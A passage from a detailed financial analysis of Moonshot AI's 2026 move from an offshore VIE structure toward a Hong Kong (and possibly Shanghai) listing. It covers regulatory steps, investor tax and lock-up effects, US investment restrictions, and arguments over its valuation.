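In April 2025 Yan and the employee set up a new company, with its own subsidiary, to hold licences. The next month a foreign investor put 20,303 yuan (less than $3,000) into Shanghai MiniMax for a 1% stake. Chinese start-ups often take such an investment before an offshore group buys them from the group's own founder. China requires special approval for such a purchase if the company is purely domestic, and companies generally treat a business with a foreign shareholder as outside that rule.

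Another part of the MiniMax group then bought all of Shanghai MiniMax for 9.9 million yuan (about $1.4 million). In June the group cancelled the contracts and moved two domain names and two software copyrights to the new companies for 4.36 million yuan. The new companies obtained the licences for the apps. Shanghai MiniMax no longer needed a licence, so the limit on foreign ownership no longer applied to it.

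MiniMax ended its contractual control of the operating company about six months before its shares began trading. After that, the Cayman parent owned all of MiniMax's main operating businesses, and the licensed companies only provided services to them. An automated summary on Caixin's website nevertheless calls MiniMax a VIE listing.

The exercise took about three months and cost around $2 million in payments, mostly between parties connected to the group. MiniMax's investors didn't have to do anything because they kept the same shares in the same Cayman company. Moonshot could probably have copied each of these steps, but in 2026 that was no longer enough.

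### What the CSRC changed in 2026

The CSRC has never formally banned VIEs, but it has cleared few of them. Of 470 filings between the start of the new system in 2023 and 17 April 2026, only 28 involved a VIE, according to Caixin. One came from Manycore Tech, a Hangzhou software company cleared on 12 February. Over the next two months, the CSRC cleared no other company with a VIE, and no new applications from such companies appeared.

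Until March 2026, red-chip companies without a VIE had an easier time listing in Hong Kong. They made up about a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings that Chinese authorities approved in 2025, if Invezz summarised Reuters' legal data correctly. But that March the CSRC said it had told some companies registered abroad but operating mainly in China to dismantle their offshore structures. That description fits both Moonshot and MiniMax, though MiniMax had already been trading for two months.

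It is less clear why the CSRC acted then. The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to restructure corporate framework for HK IPO* attributes the move to fear of capital outflows. The proceeds of a Cayman company's listing belong to a foreign company, which can keep them abroad. Bloomberg describes an effort to strengthen oversight and simplify compliance after a rush of Hong Kong listings. Both explanations are plausible and apply especially to a developer of advanced AI.

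StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer, gave way first and turned its mainland business into a joint stock company on 3 April. It had less to lose than Moonshot because many of its backers were state funds. A mainland structure suited those funds, since Chinese state investors need extra approvals to hold shares in an offshore company. Moonshot had raised most of its money from dollar funds and the offshore arms of Chinese internet companies. Caixin also reported that the law firm King & Wood Mallesons was advising AI companies that month not to rush to dismantle their structures.

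### Moonshot's path from April to December

Moonshot first asked for an exemption to keep its VIE structure, but gave up when it became clear that Beijing was unlikely to grant one, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. The CSRC expects a company to show that it needs a VIE, and MiniMax had just shown that a chatbot developer could do without one.

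The table gives the main steps and the kind of evidence for each.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Moonshot has not decided whether to dismantle its structure | Three unnamed people |
| Before mid-May | It seeks an exemption and gives up | Unnamed people |
| Week of 18 May | It emails shareholders that it will dismantle the structure | Unnamed people |
| By 18 July | It sends shareholders a resolution on a Hong Kong listing | Unnamed people |
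| 29 July | Its mainland company becomes a joint stock company | Corporate register |
| About 1 September | It applies confidentially to the exchange | Unnamed people |
| By 4 September | It appoints Bank of America and considers raising up to $5 billion | Unnamed people |
| By 10 September | It considers a second listing in Shanghai | Unnamed people |
| By 7 October | It aims to list in the first quarter of 2027 | Unnamed people |
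| By 13 November | It is closing the Cayman company and moving investors' stakes | Unnamed people |

Only the July conversion is confirmed by a public record, but the other steps are consistent with the rules and with one another. Caixin estimates that unwinding an offshore structure takes six to twelve months, so a company that started in May would finish between November 2026 and May 2027. Sacra's summary of the Wall Street Journal's November report puts Moonshot's completion of the work at the early end of that range.

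金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) describes Bank of America as an overall coordinator, a role that involves managing investors' orders and advising on the price. The exchange requires an applicant to appoint all its coordinators within two weeks of applying, so news of the appointment on 4 September is also what one would expect if Moonshot had applied a few days earlier.

Moonshot seems to have done the legal work in parallel to save time. It sent out the listing resolution while it was still raising money at a $35 billion valuation, and it applied to the exchange more than two months before the report that it was closing the Cayman company. KrASIA reported in August that Moonshot had expected to finish part of the restructuring around July, but that mainland records didn't show whether it had finished all of it.

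The expected listing date slipped by one quarter. In July, *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* reported a planned listing within half a year, and in early September 金融界 still expected one in 2026. The Standard, citing International Financing Review, that month gave the last quarter of 2026 or the first of 2027. By October, Kitson mentioned only the first quarter of 2027 and said informal talks with investors could take place that month. The delay is short given how much Moonshot had to reorganise, and the rule on the age of accounts may have made it welcome.

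At the $50 billion valuation of its last private round, Moonshot would sell about 6% of the company to raise $3 billion, or about 9% to raise $5 billion. Either offering would be far larger than its rivals' IPOs in January.

By early December there were no reports that Moonshot had received its CSRC notice, passed a hearing or set a price, so a first-quarter listing still depended on several steps whose timing Moonshot didn't control. The lack of reports is normal for a confidential applicant until a few weeks before the listing, so it isn't evidence of trouble.

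### Two matters that could hold up clearance

Article 8 of the CSRC's measures lists companies that may not list abroad at all. Two of its grounds are uncomfortable for Moonshot.

One ground is a serious ownership dispute over the shares of a controlling shareholder. Yang and his co-founder Zhang Yutao have never fully settled their dispute with Recurrent AI, their previous company. In a letter of 11 March 2026, Recurrent's lawyers told Moonshot's investors that the two men had misled Recurrent's investors and enriched themselves at the company's expense, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). Reuters could not verify the claims, which Yang has denied. In 2024 his lawyer said the case had no legal or factual basis.

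The letter was sent three days before Bloomberg reported the $18 billion talks, so the investors who received it knew about the dispute when they considered the new price. By October the executives were negotiating a settlement ahead of the listing. A claim to some of Yang's Moonshot shares might count as an ownership dispute, though a claim for money alone probably wouldn't. Caixin had reported in September that the negotiations concerned equity. With Moonshot worth $50 billion, Yang can afford a generous settlement, and Recurrent has a strong reason to hold out for one before the IPO.

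The other ground is an unfinished investigation into suspected crimes or major violations of the law. The internet regulator's reported inquiry into user data that reached Anthropic may never become a formal case. But the CSRC consults other government bodies about applicants, and it is unlikely to clear Moonshot before the internet regulator is satisfied.

Moonshot brought in several large state-backed investors during the summer in the hope of winning approval, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026). State-owned China Mobile had already joined the May round. Government shareholders give parts of the Chinese state a financial interest in approval, but they don't guarantee it.

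### What the change means for holders of dollar shares

If Moonshot closes its Cayman company, every investor in it will need something in exchange for their shares. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* reports that in May Moonshot planned a joint venture in which foreign backers could hold stakes, and that Bloomberg's sources said dollar funds could stay. According to TMTPost, the Wall Street Journal reported in November that Moonshot would buy back early investors' Cayman shares and the investors would put the money into its main company in mainland China.

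The buyback price affects how much tax an investor could owe. Suppose a fund paid $10 million for shares that are now worth $100 million. If Moonshot buys them back for $100 million, the fund gains $90 million. Under a 2015 notice, China's tax authority can tax foreigners who sell Chinese businesses indirectly through offshore companies, normally at 10% of the gain. The fund could owe $9 million and have only $91 million to reinvest, so its new stake would be 9% smaller, even though it hadn't sold anything in the ordinary sense.

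If Moonshot instead buys the shares back for the original $10 million and lets the fund reinvest at the same low price, the fund keeps its whole stake and shows no gain until it sells. The tax authority can object to an artificial price, so such deals need careful negotiation. The terms of Moonshot's buyback aren't public, but it can hardly be paying everyone the current value at once. Buying back a third of a $50 billion company would cost nearly $17 billion, more than twice what Moonshot raised from January to July.

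Investors also have to renegotiate the protections that came with their preferred shares, either adapting them for a mainland shareholders' agreement or dropping them. Losing these protections may matter little to many investors, because companies normally cancel such rights when they list anyway. But if the IPO failed, the investors would hold a stake in a mainland company with weaker protection than they had paid for.

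Investors will also have to wait longer to sell. Under Article 160 of China's Company Law, shareholders may not sell shares issued before a company's public offering until a year after it lists. MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company and isn't subject to this rule, so some of its earlier shareholders could sell after six months. Zhipu is a mainland company, and much of its stock stays locked up until January 2027. If Moonshot lists in February 2027, an investor who bought at the $18 billion valuation could sell on the exchange no earlier than February 2028. Before then, Moonshot would also have to file with the CSRC to convert the investor's shares into H shares.

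After the year, foreign holders should be able to sell in Hong Kong dollars and take the money out. TMTPost adds that investors may still be able to deal in US dollars through an entity outside the mainland, which would help funds that have to report and repay in that currency. It is unclear how that would work. The change will therefore probably delay dollar investors and leave them with some tax to pay, but let them keep their stakes. In return, they will own the business itself rather than a set of contracts with it, and without the change there might have been no listing.

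### A second listing in Shanghai

A mainland joint stock company can sell H shares in Hong Kong and yuan-traded A shares in Shanghai or Shenzhen. By September, Moonshot was considering listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*. Ruberry gives two reasons: the company's need for cash and the crowded queue in Hong Kong. More than 530 companies had listing applications there in March.

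Shanghai's technology board, the STAR Market, accepts unprofitable companies. One of its listing tests requires an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year. Moonshot would meet this test on any reasonable estimate of its 2026 revenue, so it could apply once its accounts for that year are audited, probably in spring 2027. DeepSeek is aiming for the same board as early as the second quarter, according to Gordon. Zhipu and MiniMax also plan mainland listings, so four AI developers would be seeking money from mainland investors within a short time.

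A Shanghai listing would help investors in Moonshot's private rounds mostly by raising cash for the company. A and H shares in the same company trade separately, often at very different prices, and foreigners have only limited access to A shares. The Shanghai plan may also be a fallback. If Hong Kong investors balk at $50 billion, Moonshot could raise less there and sell more in Shanghai, where buyers have had few AI developers to choose from.

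### American limits on who can buy

Constantin (2026) argues in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that Washington restricted chips but not capital, and points to the Western banks working on the listing. The claim about capital is roughly true of listed shares but wrong about private ones.

Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule, Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. An American investor generally has to notify the Treasury if the company trained a model using more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and may not invest if it used more than 10²⁵. The rule also prohibits investment in AI for military or mass-surveillance use, regardless of how much computing was used to train it.

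A common estimate of training computation is

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

Training K2 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on its 32 billion active parameters and the 15.5 trillion training tokens given in Moonshot's technical report. That is 30 times the threshold for notifying the Treasury but less than a third of the threshold for the ban. Judging by K2 alone, an American fund could legally have bought Moonshot shares if it notified the Treasury.

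K3 almost certainly crossed the higher threshold. If the 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly used to train it were H200s, each could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training runs typically achieve around 35% of that rate, so together the chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 17 days. Chips a quarter as fast would take under ten weeks, and K3 probably took longer than that to train, given its size.

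K3, which raised Moonshot's valuation, therefore also closed its private rounds to American investors. Whether they were shut out was less clear in March, before K3's release, but Moonshot had already said it was raising money to build K3, so a cautious American fund would have stayed away. This may be one reason why the known new investors in the May round were all Chinese.

The rule also affects foreign venture funds, because an American who puts more than $2 million into one generally needs a written promise that the fund won't use the money for prohibited deals. American pension funds and universities have long been important backers of Chinese venture funds. The restructuring could create a new problem for some of them. The rule doesn't cover shares bought before 2025, but a fund that sells its Cayman shares back and then buys into the mainland company may have made a new investment.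 Lawyers can argue that it is the same holding in another form, but an investor with a lot at stake would want the Treasury to agree first.

Publicly traded shares are exempt, so Americans should be able to buy Moonshot on the exchange once trading has begun. It is less clear whether they can buy new shares in the IPO, because investors commit to those before trading begins, and cornerstone investors commit earliest. American institutions may wait for the first day of trading. If so, Moonshot would have to find buyers for $3 billion to $5 billion of shares mainly in Asia, Europe and the Gulf. $5 billion would be more than a third of what all Hong Kong IPOs raised in the very strong first quarter of 2026.

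The exemption would also no longer apply if the US Treasury added Moonshot to its separate list of Chinese companies with alleged military or surveillance links. Americans may not buy even the publicly traded shares of companies on that list. The Treasury Secretary has talked of blacklisting Moonshot without making clear which list he meant. Zhipu went public despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, but that list restricts what American companies may sell to Zhipu, not who may own its shares.

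In December 2025 Congress passed a law that strengthens the legal basis for the investment limits and gives the Treasury 450 days to write new rules. That period ends in March 2027, within weeks of Moonshot's planned listing, so investors deciding whether to buy in the IPO may not know which American rules will apply to their shares.

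## Analysts' and investors' arguments about the price

Stockbrokers set target prices for listed shares, so their research in 2026 covered Zhipu and MiniMax but not Moonshot. The people who knew most about Moonshot's price had usually invested in the company or worked on its deals.

### The shareholders' case

The most detailed public defence comes from Cathay Innovation, a venture capital firm that invests in China, Europe and the United States. *Behind the Term Sheet* (Barrier and Nie, 2026), published on 1 July, before K3 came out, explains why the firm bought into Moonshot and then invested twice more. Its argument is probably close to what a buyer at the March price believed.

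The shareholders' first argument is Moonshot's growth. They write that within twenty days of K2.5's release in January, Moonshot's monthly revenue exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. Bloomberg's single source made a similar claim in March, and it is more credible now that named shareholders have repeated it. But they also write both that revenue then doubled every month and that annual recurring revenue tripled in the three months after March. Doubling every month would have increased it eightfold. Tripling fits the other reports and means growth of about 44% a month, which is still very fast.

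Second, they say K2.5 cost customers about a fifth as much per token as the leading closed models, at a time when companies' AI bills were outgrowing their budgets. They also argue that Moonshot's models are no less capable than those of other leading developers, although Moonshot had raised about $5 billion since its founding and the others had each raised tens of billions.

Cathay's praise of small budgets goes too far, though it is fair to say that Moonshot came surprisingly close to its rivals for the money. The American government's tests had found K2.5's predecessor clearly behind in software engineering. If Anthropic's copying accusations are right, some of Moonshot's savings came from its rivals' spending. Moonshot also raised another $3.5 billion in the same month that Cathay published its praise.

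Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring Global Investments, had a different reason for optimism about Chinese developers. He told Bloomberg in February, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, that foreign models had little access to the Chinese market, "giving local model makers a clear run". This was a better argument for Zhipu than for Moonshot, whose overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue that month. Moonshot had to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic abroad.

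### Moonshot compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

Chinese developers also looked cheap next to American ones. In January, Xu called the valuations of Zhipu and MiniMax "tiny" compared with those of the American giants (*MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions*). By late February, the American funding rounds were lifting Chinese AI shares, which Business Standard's *China defies global 'AI scare trade' as investors chase winners* called a halo effect.

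The table compares the companies using March 2026 figures. Anthropic's revenue comes from *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026). OpenAI's is an annualized figure, calculated by multiplying the $2 billion a month reported in Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026) by twelve.

| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
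|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $18 billion (sought) | $0.1 billion | 180 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | $19 billion | 20 |

Anthropic's valuation was 21 times Moonshot's, but its revenue was 190 times as large. Relative to revenue, Moonshot was valued nine times as highly as Anthropic and five times as highly as OpenAI. At Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue, Moonshot would have been worth about $2 billion.

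The table slightly understates Anthropic's multiple because its investors agreed their price in February, when its annualised revenue was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). That gives a multiple of 27. All three revenue figures are also based on a short period, scaled up to a year. The Information columnist Peers complained in April that such figures were "not exactly what investors need to know" and wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to go public so they would have to publish proper accounts.

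The shareholders' best reply is that a small company growing faster deserves a higher multiple. But Anthropic was also growing fast, with annualised revenue that more than doubled between the end of 2025 and early March 2026. At a price of $18 billion, Moonshot would have needed ARR of $900 million, nine times what it had, to bring its multiple down to 20.

Moonshot's price looks more reasonable when compared with that of a younger Anthropic. In March 2025 Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion on ARR of about $1.4 billion, or 44 times, according to JPMorgan figures in Wallstreetcn's *Soaring 5-8 Times Upon Listing* (2026). That is close to the 50 times ARR that Moonshot was seeking in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic's valuation then rose sixfold in eleven months. The comparison gives less support to Moonshot's March price, because its revenue then was a fourteenth of Anthropic's in March 2025.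 It also assumes that Moonshot will do as well as one of the industry's greatest successes, which a buyer can't take for granted.

### Scarcity and the fear of missing out

Sceptics could point to how the buyers behaved. Cheng's *Moonshot AI sparks investor frenzy as Z.ai and MiniMax reset valuation benchmarks* described the February round as a "scramble" and perhaps the biggest wave of bandwagoning in the industry since early 2023. One person close to the deal said pension funds and other institutions had been pressing the venture firms that manage their money to take part. Investors who had missed the previous round drove the new one, and they had to move quickly to get shares.

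In May 2025, a managing partner of Cathay Capital, Cathay Innovation's parent group, said the firm did not invest in general-purpose language models. Less than a year later, Cathay Innovation's investment committee unanimously approved an investment in Moonshot in ten minutes. Barrier and Nie say their team had followed the company since its first round and was waiting for a clear winner, and K2.5 may well have persuaded them. But by the time Cathay was reported to be joining the round, Zhipu and MiniMax were worth four or five times their IPO valuations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cathay acted out of conviction or fear of missing out.

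Some investors treated scarcity as a reason to buy. Schwyn (2026), who works in private equity at the Swiss fund manager Pictet, wrote in January that the rush for Zhipu and MiniMax shares showed how scarce such fast-growing AI companies were. Paying extra for scarce shares can make sense as long as the buyer can sell while such shares are still scarce.

In a note of 22 April, summarised by Wallstreetcn, JPMorgan estimated that the scarcity premium on Zhipu and MiniMax would last another 6 to 12 months and said that a Moonshot listing would help to end it. The bank cited as a precedent Cambricon, once the only specialist AI chip company listed on the mainland. Three rivals listed in December 2025 and January 2026. Analysts raised their forecasts of Cambricon's revenue by 17% and of its earnings by 26%, but its shares fell slightly in the new year, and investors paid 25% to 30% less for each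 yuan of expected revenue or earnings.

On that estimate, the scarcity premium would be gone by late April 2027. If Moonshot listed in early 2027, investors who bought at the March price could not sell their shares on an exchange before 2028. Unless they found a private buyer sooner, the premium they paid would probably disappear before they could sell.

Yang warned in September of a possible glut, as the smaller developers 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun were also preparing to list. DeepSeek was competing for the same money. But investors' appetite was still strong in the summer. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June. Its founder and a state fund supplied part of the money, but commercial investors such as Tencent wanted the shares enough to agree not to sell for five years and to have no vote.

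### Competition, costs and backers who are rivals

JPMorgan's April note recommended Zhipu and MiniMax, but it also gave a reason not to pay so much for a Chinese developer. JPMorgan calculated that investors were already assuming that Zhipu would reach ARR of about $1 billion by the end of 2026 and MiniMax about $700 million, and that both would then grow as Anthropic had. Anthropic's ARR grew from $1.4 billion to more than $5 billion in 2025 with few direct competitors, whereas six to eight companies might have to share the same opportunity in China.

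Moonshot's competitors included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which were all pushing AI tools for businesses and could afford to give products away. Cheng describes how they handed out cash and free drinks over the Lunar New Year to attract people to their AI apps. Kimi had already lost many of its users when DeepSeek's free app took off in early 2025.

Defenders of the price argue that business customers will pay for a better model. Zhipu nearly doubled its API prices in early 2026 and demand stayed strong, but MiniMax halved the price of its main model in June. When customers can switch easily, the developer with the best model benefits, and in March nobody could know how often that would be Moonshot.

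Yin Qi, the chairman of StepFun, estimated that developing competitive base models costs 3 to 5 billion yuan ($420 million to $700 million) a year. StepFun was also raising money, so Yin had reason to stress the expense, but the accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax suggest that the estimate was reasonable or even low. Moonshot's ARR in March would have covered less than a quarter of that amount, before the cost of serving customers. Shareholders can argue that Moonshot's models use computing power efficiently, which reduces the cost of each answer, but a better model still needs another large training run.

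Alibaba and Tencent own shares in Moonshot and develop competing models, and The Next Web reports that both also backed DeepSeek's funding round. Their investment is therefore weak evidence that they expected Moonshot to win, because a company that invests in several rivals benefits whichever one succeeds and may sell them all computing power in the meantime. But few investors understand the Chinese market better, and they probably would not have kept buying shares if they thought Moonshot posed no competitive threat.

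### How K3 changed the argument

In early June, before K3's release, The Next Web called 150 times sales, Moonshot's multiple at a $30 billion valuation, "frothy by any standard" and asked whether Chinese developers could grow into their valuations before public investors judged them. Moonshot's ARR grew fivefold between April and August, so the same valuation was 30 times August's ARR, below OpenAI's multiple in March.

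K3 also weakened the claim that Moonshot would win by being cheap. Its output costs about a third as much as that of Anthropic's Fable, not a fifth, and far more than that of Zhipu's or DeepSeek's models. This higher pricing fit JPMorgan's view in August. According to Longport's *JPMorgan*, the bank preferred developers that could charge for the most capable models over those that relied on low prices, though it still doubted whether independent developers could compete with ByteDance and Kuaishou in video.

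By September even Yang, a sceptic, thought Moonshot might well get its $50 billion valuation. But he doubted the valuation would last unless sales kept growing at triple-digit rates and the company eventually made money. In November TMTPost pointed out that the $50 billion was a private funding valuation and that public investors could set a different price at the IPO.

### Warnings from officials

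On 30 March, four days after Bloomberg reported Moonshot's talks with banks, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's de facto central bank, warned of "stretched valuations in A.I.-related equities" in its *Half-Yearly Monetary and Financial Stability Report* (2026). The warning concerned shares around the world and named no company.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's chief executive, Eddie Yue, later warned that an AI bubble could burst. Lo and Cheng, in *Hong Kong must brace for AI bubble risk and quantum computer threat*, report that Yue was worried about the growing use of debt to pay for AI and did not know whether the technology would earn a good return. The concern about debt applies less to Moonshot, which has raised its known funding by selling shares, but the uncertainty about returns applies fully. Yue's job is to keep banks safe, and he has less reason than a broker or a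 shareholder to talk prices up.

Mainland officials discouraged speculation while encouraging AI companies to list. On 6 June Wu Qing, the chairman of the CSRC, warned fund managers against speculation and "concept hype" and urged them to finance new technology, according to RTHK's *Fund bosses warned against making a quick buck* (2026). On 17 June he promised to "strictly investigate and punish" market abuses, including listed companies exaggerating their AI abilities to raise their share price, according to Inside Telecom's *Beijing Vows to Punish AI Stock Hype, Opens STAR Market* (2026). In the same speech he opened one of the STAR Market's more flexible listing tests to AI companies and offered to support good model developers that wanted to go public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

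Zhipu's shares reached their record five days later. The promise of support probably mattered more to investors than the threat of punishment.

### The brokers' forecasts and what happened

JPMorgan began covering Zhipu and MiniMax on 10 February, a month before the $18 billion talks became public. It expected revenue to grow by an average of 127% a year at Zhipu and 138% at MiniMax until 2030, and both companies to make a profit by 2029, according to Oninvest's *China's two AI tigers have doubled since their IPOs*. At those rates, each company's revenue would grow from its 2025 level to about $6 billion in 2030.

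The table shows JPMorgan's target prices over time. The February target comes from Deep News' *JPMorgan Initiates MiniMax with Overweight Rating*, the target repeated in June comes from Research Reports (2026), and the changes on 15 June come from Byoviral's *Zhipu Shares Surge 48% After JPMorgan Raises Price Target* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Company | Target | Share price at the time | Later prices |
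|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | MiniMax | HK$700 | About HK$515 | HK$1,220 on 10 March |
| 22 April | Zhipu | HK$950 | HK$1,001 the next day | HK$2,980 on 22 June; HK$460.80 on 22 October |
| 22 April, repeated 4 June | MiniMax | HK$1,100 | – | HK$396 on 12 June |
| 15 June | Zhipu | HK$1,400 | HK$1,097 at the previous close | HK$2,980 on 22 June; HK$460.80 on 22 October |
| 15 June | MiniMax | HK$400 | HK$396 at the previous close | HK$87.40 on 25 November |

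Analysts' price targets mostly followed the market. JPMorgan repeated its HK$1,100 target for MiniMax on 4 June, then cut it to HK$400 on 15 June, almost exactly the last closing price. The targets were for December 2026, and on 25 November MiniMax closed at less than a quarter of the lowered target.

The bank's other predictions were better. In its April note, it predicted that MiniMax would face more selling than Zhipu in the second half of the year, because 39% of MiniMax's shares would become tradable in July, compared with 5.8% of Zhipu's. It also named a new price war as one development that would make it more cautious, and MiniMax cut its prices within two months.

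Its sales forecasts were, if anything, too low. Both companies' revenue grew at more than twice the forecast rate in the first half of 2026. JPMorgan thought MiniMax's April share price reflected an expected ARR of $700 million by December, and ARR reportedly reached $800 million in August. The shares still collapsed, as investors decided to pay far less for each dollar of sales. Moonshot's valuation could likewise fall even if the company meets its revenue target.

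Banks that publish stock research have a reason to be optimistic, because they also earn fees when companies sell shares. Zhipu and MiniMax sold about $6 billion of shares and convertible bonds in July alone. Bank of America started covering Zhipu in June with a price target of HK$1,250, according to AllMind AI's *Zhipu surges 33% as Wall Street raises bets on China AI*, and by September it was working on Moonshot's listing. There is no evidence that one led to the other, but a bank hoping for that work would have had little to gain from telling clients that Chinese AI developers were overpriced. Still, JPMorgan's cut to MiniMax shows that analysts do sometimes publish unwelcome views, though late.

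### Why the later price doesn't settle the matter

Moonshot had completed a round at $35 billion by July, but that doesn't prove that the $18 billion price in March was right or too low, because a later price can also fall. A buyer of Zhipu shares at HK$1,097 on 12 June had nearly tripled their money ten days later, and by 22 October had lost more than half of it.

Moonshot's investors haven't been able to sell on an exchange at any of the later prices. The people who set those prices looked at the same listed rivals as the March investors and had the same hopes for an IPO, so the agreement between the two groups is only partly independent.

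Even a gain that investors could cash in would not show that they had judged the risk correctly. For example, if Moonshot had a one-in-three chance in March of producing a hit model and being worth $50 billion, and would otherwise be worth $3 billion, it was worth about $18.7 billion on average, and $18 billion was a fair price. If the chance was only one in five, the average was $12.4 billion and investors overpaid by almost half, but K3 could still have succeeded.

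Moonshot's sales growth supports the March price better than later valuations do. At $18 billion, Moonshot needed ARR of $900 million to match Anthropic's multiple, and it reportedly passed $1 billion about five months later. Investors in March therefore paid 18 times August's ARR, while those who bought MiniMax shares in late March paid 50 times. But at MiniMax's October multiple of nine times ARR, Moonshot's August ARR would justify only half the March price.
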